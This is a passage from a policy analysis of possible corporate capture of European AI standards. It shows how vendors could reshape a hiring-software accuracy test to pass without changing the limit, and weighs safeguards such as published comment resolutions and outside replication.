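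The later accusations are mostly about lobbying outside standard-setting. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a Corporate Europe Observatory report on pressure over the rules for general-purpose models. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl warned about American companies' influence on the proposal to amend the AI Act and data laws, according to Agence Europe's *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. If these reports are right, it is more plausible that the same companies would try to weaken a standard, but neither identifies a clause in a standard that the companies changed.

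The Ombudsman's finding that the Commission's review is meaningful has a similar limit. Her inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, not the companies'.

### Who usually prevails

In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli (2011) studied international standard-setting partly by surveying American and European companies. They found that expertise and money help companies influence standards but aren't enough. Companies also need to hear about proposals early and present a common position, which is easier when their national standards system fits well with the international one. European companies often had the advantage because European countries typically have one coordinated national body, while the American system is fragmented.

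This fits Shrishak's description of companies settling matters "before it comes to the table". It may also explain why an American multinational would join several European standards bodies to gain access to the better-organised system. But Büthe and Mattli mainly compare companies with one another. Their results suggest which company will get its preferred test, but offer much less evidence about whether that test will leave applicants worse off.

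*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules made by American government agencies and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies appeared to change their final rules in the direction that businesses wanted, but not in the direction that other commenters wanted. Standards committees work differently from agencies, so the result may not apply to them. Researchers could use the same method to study JTC 21, though, if it published its comments and what it did with them.

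### Changing the result without changing the limit

Suppose the accuracy standard says that hiring software may wrongly reject at most 5 percent of qualified applicants. A vendor tests its software on 1,000 of them, and it rejects 80. The vendor could leave the limit alone and propose changes to the test:

| Version of the test | Wrongly rejected | Rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All qualified applicants | 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% | Fail |
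| Leave out CVs the software can't read | 50 of 970 | 5.2% | Fail |
| Also require two recruiters to agree that an applicant is qualified | 40 of 870 | 4.6% | Pass |
| The same test, but only applicants over 50 | 17 of 170 | 10.0% | Fail |

The exemption keeps part of the harm out of the measurement, much like the holes in a cigarette filter. The 30 people with unreadable CVs still didn't get an interview, and the applicants on whom recruiters disagree may be the ones the software treats worst. Both changes still sound reasonable, because unreadable files could be treated as a technical problem rather than a ranking error, and two recruiters are more reliable than one.

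The last row matters only if the standard requires a separate result for each age group. If the clause uses "should", it only recommends reporting results by age, and the vendor can report just the 4.6 percent figure.

An honest engineer could have proposed every one of these changes, so telling capture from technical disagreement would require knowing whether the vendor had already seen how each change affected its own product.

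Delay, by contrast, postpones the whole test. Vendors of hiring software gained 16 months when legislators postponed the vendors' duties, whether or not any vendor had caused the standards to be late. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies might be slowing the work on purpose. But the committee also lacked technical experts, and a union that objects to a lax clause also delays a consensus process.

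The Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards. This would have rewarded vendors for stalling, because each month of delay in committee could have given them another month without the duties. The proposal was rejected, and fixed dates remove most of that incentive, unless vendors expect legislators to postpone the duties again.

### What each safeguard would do, and what it would cost

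Moss and Carpenter argue that researchers should study how to prevent capture as seriously as they study capture itself. For the AI standards, the options differ a good deal in which kinds of influence they could stop:

| Safeguard | What it would mainly catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of affiliations | Coordinated support from one company | Less privacy; some experts may leave |
| Published comment resolutions | Exemptions, missing subgroups, weak verbs | Staff time; less frank discussion |
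| Funded independent experts | Poor metrics and test data | Perhaps €1.2 million a year |
| Outside replication of tests | Poor metrics, test data and exemptions | Laboratory fees and perhaps a year |
| Restricted citation | Faults that officials can see in the text | Legal uncertainty for firms using the standard |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. A rule that required consultants to name their clients would have immediately revealed that the seven experts had the same line manager, but not whether their proposal was bad.

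Published comment resolutions would be more useful, because they would show who asked for each change and whether the committee accepted it. If removing personal details took ten minutes per comment, one person could prepare all 1,288 enquiry comments on EN 18286 in a little over five weeks. Researchers would have to read the comments rather than just count them, since a company might have 50 spelling corrections accepted and the one change it cared about rejected. The enquiry comments would not show what the working group had settled earlier, so the published record should also include major changes to earlier drafts.

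Independent experts could object while a clause is still easy to change. Assigning two full-time experts to each of five drafts, at €120,000 per expert, would cost €1.2 million a year, almost as much as ANEC's average EU grant for consumer work on every kind of standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also recommends helping subject-matter experts contribute to standards. Whoever pays the experts would have to avoid influencing them, and those who leave industry for this work may want to go back.

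Outside replication is the best protection against a bad test, but only if the outsiders may change the method. If RIVM had only repeated the ISO test, it would have obtained much the same low readings and found nothing wrong. An outside laboratory testing hiring software should put the unreadable CVs back in and measure how the error rate changes. It would need access to the software and to real job applications, which raises privacy problems as well as costs. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that an AI benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Such an institute could also run these modified tests.

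Restricted citation, which the Commission used for passwords in radio equipment, can deal with an exemption or a vague clause once officials notice it. But it comes late, when firms may already have built their products around the standard.

None of the five measures would do much about delay, and replication could add to it. BEUC proposes another measure, letting the Commission decide in its request whether a standard should be drafted only within the European system or together with ISO and IEC. This could have avoided much of the argument over ISO/IEC 42001. However, drafting only within the European system would mean less help from international experts and a greater chance that exporters would have to test the same product twice.

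If the budget allowed only two safeguards, the best pair would be published comment resolutions and outside replication. Replication could show that leaving out unreadable CVs hides a large share of the wrongly rejected applicants, and the published comments could show which company asked for that exemption and what reason it gave.
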